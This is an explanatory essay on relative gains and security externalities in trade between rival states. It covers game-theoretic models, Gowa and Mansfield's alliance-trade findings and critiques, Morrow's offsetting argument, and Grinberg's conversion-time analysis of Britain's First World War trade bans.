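# Cumulative Gains, Security Externalities and Compounding Advantage in Cooperation with Rivals

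## Why a rival's gains can matter

States sometimes turn down agreements that would make them richer because a rival would gain more. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have a national income of $1,000 billion a year and can sign a trade agreement worth $4 billion a year to A and $10 billion a year to B. Whether A should refuse depends on what B can do with its extra $10 billion a year.

The $4 billion is A's absolute gain, the change in its own position compared with having no agreement. A's relative gain is what A gets compared with what B gets, and it is negative here because A gains $6 billion less than B. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, treat the difference between the two payoffs as the standard way to make this comparison. Proportions can give a different answer. If A had started with an income of $100 billion and B with $400 billion, the same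 agreement would widen the gap in dollars but raise A's income from 25 per cent of B's to about 25.4 per cent. A government concerned with how many ships B can afford for each of its own would then have no reason to object to the agreement.

If B's wealth had no effect on A's future, A should sign, because $4 billion is better than nothing. But if A expects B to use its new income in ways that harm A, it should weigh that harm against its own gain. When A gains $4 billion and B gains $10 billion, A should refuse if it expects to lose more than 40 cents for every dollar B gains. If they split the same $14 billion evenly, A could accept a loss of up to a dollar for every dollar B gains. A payment from B to A can therefore make A willing to sign an agreement it would otherwise reject.

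A may also refuse the agreement only to hold out for a better split. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues from such bargaining that "all gains are relative because all goods are divisible", because when two states divide a dollar, one can get more only if the other gets less. This is true of dividing a fixed sum, but not of choosing between this agreement and no agreement, since A's $4 billion is not taken from B. Bargaining can explain delay and hard terms, but a state that fears its rival's future power may reject even an equal split.

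An agreement's positional stakes are the part of its value, if any, that depends on how the two rivals rank after carrying it out. Hospitals that A builds with $4 billion from an agreement are worth the same to A whatever B builds, but command of a strait that both navies use depends on which has the stronger fleet there. If the agreement would let B overtake A in the strait, and A values its lead at $5 billion a year, the positional stakes outweigh the $4 billion and A does better to refuse. A can suffer this loss without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also influence how they settle the issues in dispute.

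### Promises that nobody enforces

B could offer to spend its $10 billion only on hospitals. If two companies wrote such a promise into a contract, one could sue the other for breaking it. No court or other authority can enforce promises between states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that states cannot guarantee they will keep their word, and that the risk of a breach can block an agreement that would leave everyone better off. He also observed that governments often do bind themselves to such agreements, and asked why they succeed in some cases and fail in others.

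Kenneth Waltz was more pessimistic. He was a leading theorist of the realist school, which holds that states must look after their own security because nobody else will. In a 1979 passage reproduced in the Open University's *Relative gains*, he held that even the prospect of large gains for both sides will not bring two states to cooperate while each "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". The same teaching text describes a separate worry, that lopsided trade may leave one state dependent on another for a good such as oil and exposed to threats to cut off the supply. A state could face this danger even if it gained more from the trade than its partner did, because the danger comes from what the partner can withhold.

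In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars disputed how far the fear of a partner's larger gain limits cooperation between states. Liberal institutionalists expected international institutions to help states work together. Realists such as Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy inhibits cooperation. Much of the debate came to focus on when states have reason to care about relative gains at all.

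One such condition is the identity of the partner. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, even many realists expect the concern to matter greatly only in sensitive relationships, such as those with a powerful and hostile rival, and less with states that pose little threat. Yeung and Quek found a similar pattern among Americans surveyed in August 2018, during the trade war between China and the United States. They asked respondents about a proposal to lift import limits. Everyone in this part of the survey read that the citizens of both countries would gain, and a random half also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more. The extra sentence lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the partner was China and by 0.29 points when it was an unnamed country, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

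Other respondents considered a proposal to impose limits that would help Americans and hurt foreigners. Support fell when they learned that the foreigners would lose more than Americans gained, even when the foreigners were Chinese. The Americans surveyed therefore wanted to do better than a rival but had little desire to ruin it. Yeung and Quek also describe an earlier experiment by Rousseau, in which Americans were more willing to accept an agreement with small gains for the United States and major gains for Russia or Canada than one with the same terms for China or Japan. Japan was an American ally, so military fear alone is unlikely to explain the answers. Surveys of citizens are weak evidence about governments, and Yeung and Quek asked about the welfare of citizens, so it is unclear whether respondents were thinking about military power, economic rivalry or fairness.

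### The prisoner's dilemma and the value of the next round

The usual model of cooperation without an enforcer is the prisoner's dilemma. In Oye's telling, the authorities suspect two prisoners of a major crime but have enough evidence to convict them only of a minor one. If both stay silent, both receive light sentences. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other receives a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both receive moderate sentences.

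Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S: the temptation to inform on a silent partner, the reward for joint silence, the punishment when both inform, and the sucker's payoff for staying silent alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Two trading states face the same structure if each would most like to sell into the other's open market while it protects its own. With illustrative numbers, and A's payoff first in each pair:

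| | B keeps its market open | B closes its market |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its market open** | 3, 3 (both get R) | 0, 5 (A gets S, B gets T) |
| **A closes its market** | 5, 0 (A gets T, B gets S) | 1, 1 (both get P) |

If B's market is open, A gets 5 by closing its own and 3 by leaving it open. If B's market is closed, A gets 1 by closing and 0 by staying open. A therefore does better by closing, whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both close and get 1, when both could have had 3 by staying open. Not every trade relationship has this form. Oye points out that a government of pure economic liberals would want an open market whatever others did, so it would not be tempted to cheat. If one side prefers mutual closure to mutual openness, a case Oye calls Deadlock, no bargain can benefit both.

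Repetition can change the result, because a state that cheats today may be punished later. If each side keeps its market open as long as the other does, and closes it for good after the first breach, how strongly that threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ. This is the present value of one unit of payoff received in the next round. It is lower when a state is more impatient or the relationship is more likely to end. A state that values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the relationship will be over by then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855.

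Keeping the agreement yields R in every round, and the present value of that stream is R/(1 − δ). Breaking it yields T once and P in every round afterwards, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, so a state with a δ of 0.855 has good reason to keep its market open. The formula is consistent with Jervis's (1978) conclusion from the same game that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side brings little, mutual cooperation brings a lot, and mutual noncooperation is harmful. Jervis also counted a small loss from being exploited among the favourable conditions. The formula omits that loss, S, because it assumes the other side will begin by cooperating. A government that doubts this has to consider S as well.

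The threat works only if each side can tell when the other has cheated, which Oye treats as a condition of successful reciprocity. It also works only if neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Concern with a rival's gains makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose each state subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own because it expects the other's gains to do it that much harm. T stays at 5, since the exploited side gets nothing, but R falls from 3 to 1.5 and P from 1 to 0.5. The minimum discount factor for cooperation rises from 0.50 to about 0.78. If each state subtracts the whole of the other's payoff, R and P both fall to zero and no δ below 1 can sustain cooperation.

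The arithmetic assumes two players. In that case, Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation. He found that the effect was much smaller where the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and smaller still with more than two competitors. The number of competitors matters partly because a state may accept a smaller gain than its partner's to move ahead of third parties, and a state that abstains may fall behind everyone who trades.

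### Three questions to ask of any gain

The repeated game above has the same payoffs in every round. A's threat to close its market is as painful for B in the tenth year as in the first. That assumption fails when the gains from one round change what the two sides can do in the next. After ten years of larger gains, B may be able to shrug off a closed market, or to take the strait. The harm that A should expect from each dollar in B's hands is therefore no constant of B's character or A's nerves. It depends on what kind of gain B has made, and three questions help to sort one kind from another:

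- Does the gain become military power?
- Does it help its owner take or hold other resources?
- Does it raise its owner's later growth?

The first case is a luxury import. If the agreement lets B's citizens buy A's wine more cheaply, they are better off, but they consume the gain. Apart from any money that the lower price frees for other uses, the answer to all three questions is no, and A has little reason to mind B's gain. A's government still has to consider the indirect effect, because private traders do not account for how their business affects the security of the state. Economists would call this effect a security externality.

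A steelworks that B captures in a border province can make armour plate, which adds to B's military power. The plate can equip the garrison that holds the province and the troops that threaten the next one, so the steelworks is a cumulative resource, meaning one that helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. But the steelworks may produce about the same tonnage every year, so capturing it makes B's economy larger without necessarily changing its growth rate.

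For a new production technique, the answers can be the opposite. Suppose B's agronomists find a faster way to breed crop varieties. The method provides no weapons or territory, but it lets B improve its harvests sooner each year than it otherwise would. That makes it a compounding gain, one that raises later growth. A single better variety of wheat would not qualify, because it would raise the harvest once without speeding up later improvement.

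The difference between a single addition and faster growth is easy to miss at the start. If B's economy of $1,000 billion grows at 3 per cent a year instead of 2, the extra output after one year is $10 billion, the same as B's yearly gain from the trade agreement. After 25 years, the extra output is about $453 billion a year, while the trade gain, if constant, is still $10 billion.

In a repeated game, a high discount factor helps to sustain cooperation because patient players care more about the future cooperation they would lose by cheating. But a patient government also cares more about the distant years in which a rival's compounding gain is largest, so it may have more reason than an impatient one to refuse an agreement that speeds up its rival's growth.

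## How trade adds to a rival's military power

The wine that B's citizens buy from A has no military use, but the resources they save by importing it may have one. Suppose B used to employ 100,000 people in vineyards on poor soil. After the trade agreement, 60,000 of them make machinery instead, and B exchanges the machinery for as much of A's wine as the old vineyards produced. B's government could move the other 40,000 into shipyards and naval bases, and its citizens would still consume as much as they did before the agreement.

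Joanne Gowa, a political scientist at Princeton University, built a theory of trade policy on this effect and set it out at length in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade lets each country concentrate on what it produces most efficiently, so the same labour, land and capital yield more. Governments can divert part of the gain to their armed forces. Which goods the two countries trade matters little to this argument. An embargo on weapons denies B those weapons, but B can still grow stronger by importing cheap wine or shoes, as long as its government can get some of the savings.

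Merchants have no reason to consider how their trade affects their country's security. Suppose a merchant in A can make $200 on a shipment of wine to B, a rival, and B's gain from the shipment does $300 of harm to A's security. The merchant will still send the wine, because the harm, called a negative security externality, falls on the whole country as higher defence spending or greater danger, and he bears almost none of it. Trade with an ally can create a positive security externality by strengthening a country that will fight on A's side. But the merchant will not send a shipment that loses him $50, even if it would add $80 to A's security. If A leaves trade to its merchants, it will trade too much with its rivals and too little with its allies.

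### A tariff against a rival's income

When an activity harms people who have no say in it, economists often recommend taxing it. For trade with a rival, the tax would be a tariff. But a tariff makes A safer only if it reduces what B earns, and it can do that only if A has market power, meaning A buys or sells enough to change the price.

Suppose A buys 50 million barrels of oil a year from B at $70 a barrel. B's cheapest oil costs $20 a barrel to produce, and each further million barrels costs a dollar a barrel more. A's keenest buyers would pay $120 a barrel, and each further million barrels is worth a dollar a barrel less to them. Each country then gains $1,250 million a year from the trade. If A imposes a tariff of $20 a barrel, the result depends on whether B has other customers:

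| | B can sell only to A | B can sell elsewhere at $70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price A's buyers pay** | $80 | $90 |
| **Price B receives** | $60 | $70 |
| **A's imports (million barrels)** | 40 | 30 |
| **Change in A's gain** | +$350 million | −$200 million |
| **Change in B's gain** | −$450 million | none |

If B's only outlet is a pipeline to A, the tariff forces B to accept a lower price. A collects $800 million in tariff revenue, which more than covers what its buyers lose. But if B can ship the oil by tanker and sell it to others at $70, the tariff costs A $200 million and B is as rich as before. Small economies' tariffs usually have this second effect, because their purchases hardly affect the world price. Gowa's theory therefore applies mainly to large economies, and scholars have mostly tested it on trade between major powers.

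In the pipeline case, A has a reason to impose a tariff even if it does not fear B, because the tariff shifts income from B to A. If A does fear B, its best tariff is higher. Let the security weight, w, be the fraction of B's gain that A counts as its own loss. If A imports Q million barrels, A gains 100Q − 1.5Q² and B gains Q²/2, both in millions of dollars. The tariff that maximizes A's gain minus w times B's gain is 100(1 + w)/(3 + w) dollars a barrel. That is about $33 when w is 0 and $41 when w is 0.4. If B is an ally, and A counts 40 per cent of B's gain as a benefit to itself, w is −0.4 and the best tariff falls to about $23. A would allow free trade in oil only if it valued B's gain as highly as its own.

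Haim (2015), in *Alliance Networks and Trade*, lists other tools governments can use: import quotas, anti-dumping measures, export subsidies, unreasonable product standards and, in extreme cases, sanctions. A government can also favour particular partners by signing preferential trade agreements. These measures change what is profitable, so firms that think only of profit can still end up trading as their government's security policy requires.

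### When each state subtracts its rival's gain

B can put a tariff on A's machinery for the same reason that A puts one on B's oil. Each would prefer to be the only one with a tariff, but both do worse with two tariffs than with none. In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) analysed this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each state also cares about its partner's gains.

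In their game, a state gets 3 if it alone imposes a high tariff, 2 if both keep tariffs low, 1 if both raise them, and 0 if it alone keeps its tariff low. If the two states are rivals, each subtracts w times the other's payoff from its own. The payoff for cheating stays at 3, because the other side gets nothing. Free trade becomes worth 2 − 2w and mutual protection 1 − w. Substituting these values into the condition for cooperation in a repeated game gives

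δ ≥ (1 + 2w)/(2 + w).

Here δ is the discount factor, and each side again answers a breach by closing its market for good. Allies add w times the partner's payoff instead of subtracting it, and their condition is δ ≥ (1 − 2w)/(2 − w). Some values of w give these results:

| Partner | w | Gain from cheating once | Gain from free trade in each later round | Lowest δ that sustains free trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
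| **Ally** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | about 0.13 |
| **Neither ally nor rival** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Rival** | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Rival** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A rival's gains harm the agreement in two ways. Cheating becomes more attractive because it raises the cheat's income by 1 and also lowers the rival's by 2, which is worth another 0.8 to the cheat when w is 0.4. Continued free trade becomes less attractive because the rival also gains from it every year. Between allies, both effects are reversed. If w is above 0.5, an ally has no temptation to cheat and would keep its tariff low even if its partner cheated.

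Moderate fear of a rival need not stop trade. A government with a δ of 0.855, as in the earlier example, can sustain free trade until w reaches about 0.62, meaning that it counts about 62 cents of every dollar the rival gains as its own loss. Above that level, the threat of permanent closure is no longer enough to keep trade free.

That threat must work on both sides. If A has a w of 0.8 and B has a w of zero, B needs a δ of only 0.50 but A needs one of about 0.93. A's fear may then prevent an agreement that B would gladly keep. B could offer to limit its army, but no court would enforce the limit.

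Setting w requires judging how much of B's extra income will go to its forces, how soon, and how likely B is to use those forces against A. Gowa and Mansfield's formula does not supply a value for w, and James Morrow argued in 1997 that the military effect of trade gains would not often be large enough to stop trade.

The game also leaves out growth. Its four payoffs stay the same in every round, so B's past income never increases B's next gain or weakens A's threat to close its market. A government worried about a compounding gain would have to add that effect to the model.

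### Why the number of great powers might matter

By Gowa's reasoning, A has reason to open its market to an ally only if the two will still be allied when the ally's new income has become military power. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1882, but in 1915 it entered the First World War against Austria-Hungary. Any trade that made Italy richer in those years also strengthened a future enemy of Austria-Hungary.

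Suppose A counts 40 per cent of B's gain as a benefit if B stays loyal, and 40 per cent as a loss if B changes sides. If A sees a 30 per cent chance of B changing sides, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of B's gain. The lowest δ that sustains free trade is then 0.37, up from about 0.13 if B were certain to stay loyal. If B is as likely to leave as to stay, the expected benefit is zero and the threshold returns to 0.50, its level without an alliance. An unreliable alliance also lowers δ, because the trading relationship may not last.

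Gowa argued in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989) that this danger is smaller in a bipolar system, where two great powers are far stronger than any other state. Each is the other's main threat, and neither has a third power of similar strength to ally with. Their smaller allies also have few alternative partners. In a multipolar system, which has three or more great powers, states have more possible partners, so alliances are more likely to break up. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected free trade to be more common within alliances than across them, and the difference to be greater in a bipolar system.

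According to Haim, the United States helped set up the European Economic Community after the Second World War partly because trade among its European allies would make them stronger. The Soviet Union responded by promoting trade among its own allies through an organisation called COMECON. Both Cold War superpowers encouraged trade between other countries, which they would have had little reason to do if they had cared only about their own sales.

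### Exports among seven major powers

Gowa and Mansfield tested their two predictions on exports among seven major powers. They took nine separate years between 1905 and 1985 and used a gravity model, the standard way to estimate how much two countries would normally trade. By loose analogy with Newton's law, the model predicts more trade between large economies than small ones and less between distant countries than near ones. Researchers can then add political conditions and see whether trade is higher or lower than size and distance would predict. In a simple form the equation is

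ln(exports from i to j) = a + b ln(size of i) + c ln(size of j) − d ln(distance) + e(alliance).

The coefficient e measures how far exports between allies differ from those between otherwise similar countries. If the alliance term is 1 for allies and 0 for non-allies, and the logarithms are natural, an e of 0.5 (an invented figure) would mean that allies export about 65 per cent more to each other than comparable non-allies do.

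Gowa and Mansfield concluded that alliances directly increase trade by a large amount, and that this effect is stronger in a bipolar system than in a multipolar one. Their theory predicts this result if the world was multipolar before 1945 and bipolar afterwards.

But their data contain only one change from multipolarity to bipolarity, and much else changed in the same decade. After the war, the United States and its allies negotiated tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, while the Soviet Union ran a planned economy and directed much of its trade towards other communist states. The estimated effect of alliances in a gravity model could therefore include trade that these economic arrangements produced. The samples were also small. Seven countries form at most 42 exporter-importer pairs, so an estimate for any single year is likely to be imprecise.

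### Alliances, treaties and shared interests

Two countries may both trade freely and form an alliance because they want similar things. In that case, comparing allies with non-allies overstates the alliance's effect on trade. Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, tried to separate the effect of alliances from that of shared interests by adding measures of common interests and joint democracy to a gravity model of trade between the major powers from 1907 to 1990. They found more trade between democracies and between countries with common interests. Alliances generally made no difference to trade, even when the model accounted for whether the system was bipolar or multipolar.

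Attempts to replicate the 1998 study showed that its computer program had miscalculated the coefficients and the standard errors, which measure how precise the estimates are. Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1999), in *Correction to “The Political Determinants of International Trade”*, acknowledged that the errors had some effect on the results, and published corrected tables with a slightly modified interpretation. Haim adds that Gowa and Mansfield later found several coding errors that also affected the results. The 1998 estimates are therefore weak evidence that alliances have no effect. The problem of shared interests remains, because it applies to any study that compares allies with non-allies without measuring what the two governments wanted in the first place.

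Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, offered another reason for the conflicting findings. Researchers had counted three kinds of treaty as alliances: promises to defend a partner under attack, promises of neutrality or non-aggression, and ententes, which commit their members only to consult. Gowa's reasoning applies only to promises of defence. A stronger B makes A safer if B has promised to fight for A, but if B has promised only not to attack A, its added strength doesn't help defend A and makes B more dangerous if it breaks its word. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939 and sold it raw materials until Germany invaded in June 1941.

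Long studied trade between major powers from 1885 to 1990, using two alliance datasets and separating defence pacts from other treaties. Countries with a defence pact traded more with each other than non-allies did. Trade between countries with other kinds of treaty was statistically indistinguishable from trade between non-allies. An average across all alliances would therefore depend on the share of defence pacts in the sample, so two competent studies could reach different answers.

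This supports Gowa's account of why an ally's gains are welcome but counts against her account of polarity, because Long found that the link between defence pacts and trade did not depend on whether the system was bipolar. The 1993 results may have differed because defence pacts made up a larger share of alliances after 1945, so that the change in treaties looked like an effect of bipolarity. Either way, there is better evidence that allies trade more because they have promised to defend each other than that they do so only in a bipolar world.

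The kind of goods traded may matter too. In the standard theory of trade, countries exchange goods because they have different resources, as when a country with much farmland sells grain to one with many factories. Newer theory adds that countries with similar resources may also trade, because many goods become cheaper to make as output rises, so each country can specialise in certain models of car or aircraft. Gowa and Mansfield (2004), in *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade*, found that alliances had a stronger effect on trade in goods with these economies of scale than on trade in goods without them.

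Their explanation is based on a problem economists call dynamic inconsistency, in which a government makes a promise that it may later want to break. Suppose an aircraft maker in A considers building a factory big enough to supply both A and B. Before the factory exists, B's government has good reason to promise low tariffs, because it wants cheap aircraft. Once the company has sunk its money into the factory, B can raise its tariff and force the company to accept a lower price. A company that foresees this will build a smaller factory, and both countries will lose trade they wanted. If B is A's ally and counts part of A's loss as its own, it has less reason to raise the tariff, so the company has less to fear from building the larger factory.

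An ordinary alliance coefficient also doesn't account for the partner's alliances with third countries. Cuba alone could never have threatened the United States, however rich it became through trade. Haim argues that Washington restricted trade with Cuba because Cuba's gains would have strengthened the Soviet bloc in the Caribbean. A might reasonably apply a high w to a weak country with a dangerous ally, and a low w to a country that has no treaty with A but is allied with A's allies.

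To test this, Haim mapped the network of alliances and divided it into communities of states with many alliances among themselves. Belonging to the same community predicted an increase in trade about four times as large as a direct alliance did. The apparent effect of a direct alliance shrank drastically once the model included these indirect ties. Countries also traded more with the central members of their own community and less with the central members of others, as we would expect if they care which bloc grows stronger. However, shared interests could produce the same pattern, because countries in one community probably have more in common than their treaties show.

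### Reading motives from trade figures

Gowa's theory is about why governments restrict trade, but export figures record what firms bought and sold, and firms may avoid a rival country for their own reasons. Haim points out that companies are likely to see investment in a political enemy as risky, because a later quarrel could bring sanctions or cut off their business. Trade with the enemy would then be low even if governments ignored its effect on the enemy's military power. A defence pact could also reassure firms more than a promise of consultation, so the difference Long found between treaties fits both explanations.

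Trade may also cause alliances. A weak ally often adds little to a great power's security and may drag it into a war. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* suggests that great powers may form such alliances anyway to protect their commerce with weaker states from third countries and internal conflict. Consistent with this, trade made an alliance between a major and a minor power more likely to form and less likely to dissolve. If trade causes alliances, allies would trade more than non-allies even if alliances had no effect on trade. However, this finding concerns unequal partners, and most of the evidence for Gowa's theory comes from trade between major powers.

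Trade could also make a rival less dangerous. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes research by Feng, Huang, Li and Meissner. They estimate that doubling the trade between two countries lowers the probability of a militarised conflict between them by roughly 30 per cent, and find that it also makes them see each other less as enemies. If so, A should apply a lower w to a country it trades with heavily. A government that cut trade to weaken a rival's military would have to weigh that benefit against a higher risk of conflict.

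CSIS also cites its own earlier estimate that NATO membership raises trade between two countries by 12 to 27 per cent in the long run. NATO has many small members, and Gowa and Mansfield studied only major powers, so this estimate is not a direct check on their result.

Recent studies can at least follow changes over time. *Political alliances and trade* examines Europe and major economies elsewhere with a structural gravity model, which accounts for each country's alternatives in other markets. It also uses a staggered difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in trade among countries that join an alliance at different dates with the change over the same years among countries that have not joined. The paper reports significant consequences for trade and welfare. The difference-in-differences comparison removes lasting differences between countries, such as a shared border,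 but not other changes that happen at about the same time. For example, Poland joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004, so a trade study has to separate the effect of the military guarantee from that of entry into the single market.

Even a perfect estimate of how much an alliance raises trade would not show why a government restricts trade with its rivals. A government that fears a rival's total income should restrict profitable trade in general, including its own purchases of wine or oil. A government that fears particular weapons should restrict only sales of those weapons and their parts. Total exports combine the effects of both policies. Tariff schedules, lists of controlled goods and the records of the officials who drew them up would be better evidence of which fear motivated the government.

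Trade figures are also a poor guide to how strong that fear is. In Gowa and Mansfield's game, a government with a δ of 0.855 can keep its market open to a rival whether w is 0.1 or 0.6, so two governments with the same trade policy may have very different views of the danger. Exports also don't show how much of a rival's gain reaches its armed forces. If a government cuts trade because it expects a large military effect, its trade figures will look the same whether or not it is right.

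## How much of a trade gain becomes military power, and how soon

In peacetime most governments spend a few per cent of national income on their armed forces. If B treats the income from a trade agreement like any other, it will spend only a few cents of each extra dollar on weapons, and A can buy weapons too.

James Morrow's 1997 reply to the realists centres on A's ability to respond. Suppose an agreement is worth 6 to B and 4 to A, and B spends 10 per cent of its gain, or 0.6, on arms. A can match this with 0.6 from its own gain and keep 3.4 for other uses. The new weapons cancel out, so the spending is wasted, but both countries are still richer than they would be without the agreement. If A already planned to spend 10 per cent of its gain on arms, matching B takes only another 0.2.

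To generalise the example, let m be the share of its gain that B spends on arms, and let k be the amount A must spend to offset each dollar of B's arms. A is better off with the agreement when

k × m × (B's gain) < A's gain.

If k is 1 and B gains 6 while A gains 4, A is better off refusing the trade only if B spends more than two thirds of its gain on arms. If B spends 10 per cent, A is better off refusing only if B's gain is more than ten times its own. Morrow therefore concluded that concern about relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals, unless the gains are divided very unequally or a very high share of them goes to arms.

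His argument also limits the security weight, w. If A can offset B's new arms, B's extra dollar need not harm A by more than the cost of offsetting the arms it buys, which is k × m. If k is 1 and m is 10 per cent, w is 0.1. In Gowa and Mansfield's game, reducing w from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the discount factor needed for free trade between rivals from 0.75 to about 0.57.

The argument is weakest on k, the number of dollars A must spend to offset each dollar B spends on its military. If A's safety depends on having a fleet twice as large as B's, k is 2, and in the example A keeps 2.8 instead of 3.4. A must also find out what B is building in time to build something in response.

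### Conversion time

In her book *Trade in War*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn a gain from trade into usable military power, and divides it into four parts. Suppose A sells B copper. Transaction time is how long B's buyers take to agree a contract. Transport time covers moving the copper to a factory and the finished product to the front. Production time is how long the factory takes to make the copper into shell cases. If B's government benefits only by taxing the firms involved, there is also taxation time, which is how long it waits for the money.

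The time it takes to turn traded goods into military power varies widely. Grinberg notes that it takes less than a day to turn wheat into bread and about 22 months to get from a bolt to an F-35 fighter. Stockpiles make the wait longer, because an army that already has a month's supply of gunpowder gets no immediate use from more, though its government could sell the surplus and buy rations. The gain from cheap wine that worried Gowa should take especially long to become military power, since vineyard workers have to find other work before B's government can tax what they make or move them into shipyards.

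Grinberg uses these differences to explain why countries at war ban some trade with the enemy and permit the rest. In her theory, a government compares each product's conversion time with the expected length of the war, and the revenue it would lose from a ban with what it can afford to lose:

| | Enemy can convert the gain before the war ends | Enemy cannot convert it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **State can afford to lose the trade** | Ban | Allow |
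| **Losing the trade would damage its long-term security** | Allow | Allow |

The more a war threatens a state's survival, the more revenue the state will give up, so more products move into the top row. A ban does less harm to the enemy if neutral countries can replace the lost trade. According to *Trade in War*, the 1856 Declaration of Paris gave neutral ships rights that made such replacement easier, so a state that banned a sale could lose the income without depriving the enemy of the product.

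### Britain's trade with Germany in the First World War

In 1911 the British government set up a committee to plan its trade policy for a war with Germany. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, reported that Britain had imported £58 million of German goods in 1910, just under a tenth of its total imports. The Board believed Britain could not replace German sugar or coal-tar dyes. The army's General Staff would say only that it was unsafe to count on a war of less than six months, and the committee planned for a short war.

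The committee's members agreed to ban weapons and to allow "innocent" goods, those used only in civilian manufacturing. They disagreed about raw materials, which could not help Germany's army quickly but would help its government raise revenue. The committee eventually recommended banning these too. The Cabinet rejected this, so Britain entered the war in August 1914 with no restrictions on the raw materials that German industry needed.

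Britain did ban direct trade with Germany, mainly because the committee expected continued trade to anger the public. But merchants could still send most goods through neutral countries, and the Board of Trade licensed direct purchases of German dyes and potash. The first list of forbidden exports contained only about a fifth of the products that Britain eventually tried to keep from the enemy. It left out machine guns, which planners thought useful only in a war of attrition. Britain added them in February 1915, after both armies had dug in.

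Grinberg collected the dates on which Britain banned 966 products from reaching the enemy. On average, Britain took about nine months to ban finished goods, a year for intermediate goods, a year and a half for raw materials, and two years for substitutes, which manufacturers use when the usual material runs out. It banned military harnesses at the start of the war, harness leather in October 1914, and the machines for making harnesses only in December 1917.

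The pace of the bans also changed with how long British leaders expected the war to last. In March 1915 the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, predicted that success in the Dardanelles would end the war by June, and Britain added few products to the list while that hope lasted. After the first period of the war, Britain added an average of 6 to 12 products a month when its leaders expected a short war and 17 to 30 when they expected a long one. It ended the last legal trade on 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

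The order of the bans alone is weak evidence for Grinberg's theory. Officials who started with obvious weapons and worked back along the supply chain would have produced much the same sequence without thinking about time. Grinberg also had to infer conversion times from each product's place in the manufacturing process, because she could not measure them in months. The changes in pace are more persuasive, although Britain may have been more willing to sacrifice trade because a longer war was more dangerous. The committee's papers are the best evidence, because its members explicitly discussed how long a ban would take to affect Germany.

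Copper that becomes shells after an armistice cannot affect the war that has just ended, but it could matter in the next one. If A and B are at peace, B's gain can therefore threaten A even if it takes a long time to become military power, though the delay gives A more time to notice B's new forces and match them.

### Trade between enemies since 1870

If governments thought every gain from trade quickly strengthened an enemy, we would expect trade between two countries to collapse when they went to war. *Sleeping with the Enemy* (Levy and Barbieri 1999) examines whether it did for seven pairs of states since 1870. It uses an interrupted time-series model, which estimates the course of trade before a war and tests whether its level or trend changes when the war begins and after it ends.

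Levy and Barbieri found that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade. War sometimes reduced trade temporarily, but it usually did no permanent damage, and trade often increased afterwards. They concluded that both realists and liberals needed to revise their theories. Realists had expected at least one side to stop trading for fear of strengthening its enemy, and liberals had argued that the prospect of losing trade discourages countries from fighting.

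Other research shows that war does disrupt trade, including work by Glick and Taylor cited in Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*. The data are poor enough to mislead in either direction. *Trade in War* points out that figures for trade between enemies are often missing and that some researchers replace them with zeros, which would exaggerate the fall. Counting goods that reach the enemy through a neutral country as trade with the neutral would also exaggerate it. But seven pairs of states give few war years to study, so a real fall in trade could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

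Even if we knew that trade continued, we would still be uncertain about its military effect. Britain allowed some exports because it thought Germany could not use them in time, but British officials could have been wrong. It licensed some imports because its own industries needed them, and officials accepted some risk in doing so.

### Liberman's case against restricting trade

Governments have less reason to restrict trade in peacetime than in war. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because the world was becoming multipolar. He thought that because alliances change more easily in a multipolar world, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by reducing trade.

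The earlier calculation for an ally that might change sides also applies to a rival. If A sees a 30 per cent chance that B will become an equally valuable ally, A's expected w falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and the lowest δ that sustains free trade falls from 0.75 to about 0.61. Gowa argued from the same uncertainty that states have less reason to favour their allies. The two arguments are compatible, because unreliable alliances weaken the security case both for encouraging trade with friends and for discouraging it with rivals.

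Liberman also expected the gap in gains to be small between the countries that most threaten each other. If A and B each gain 5 and spend the same share on arms, the agreement leaves the difference between their forces unchanged. This is less reassuring when gains compound than when they occur only once.

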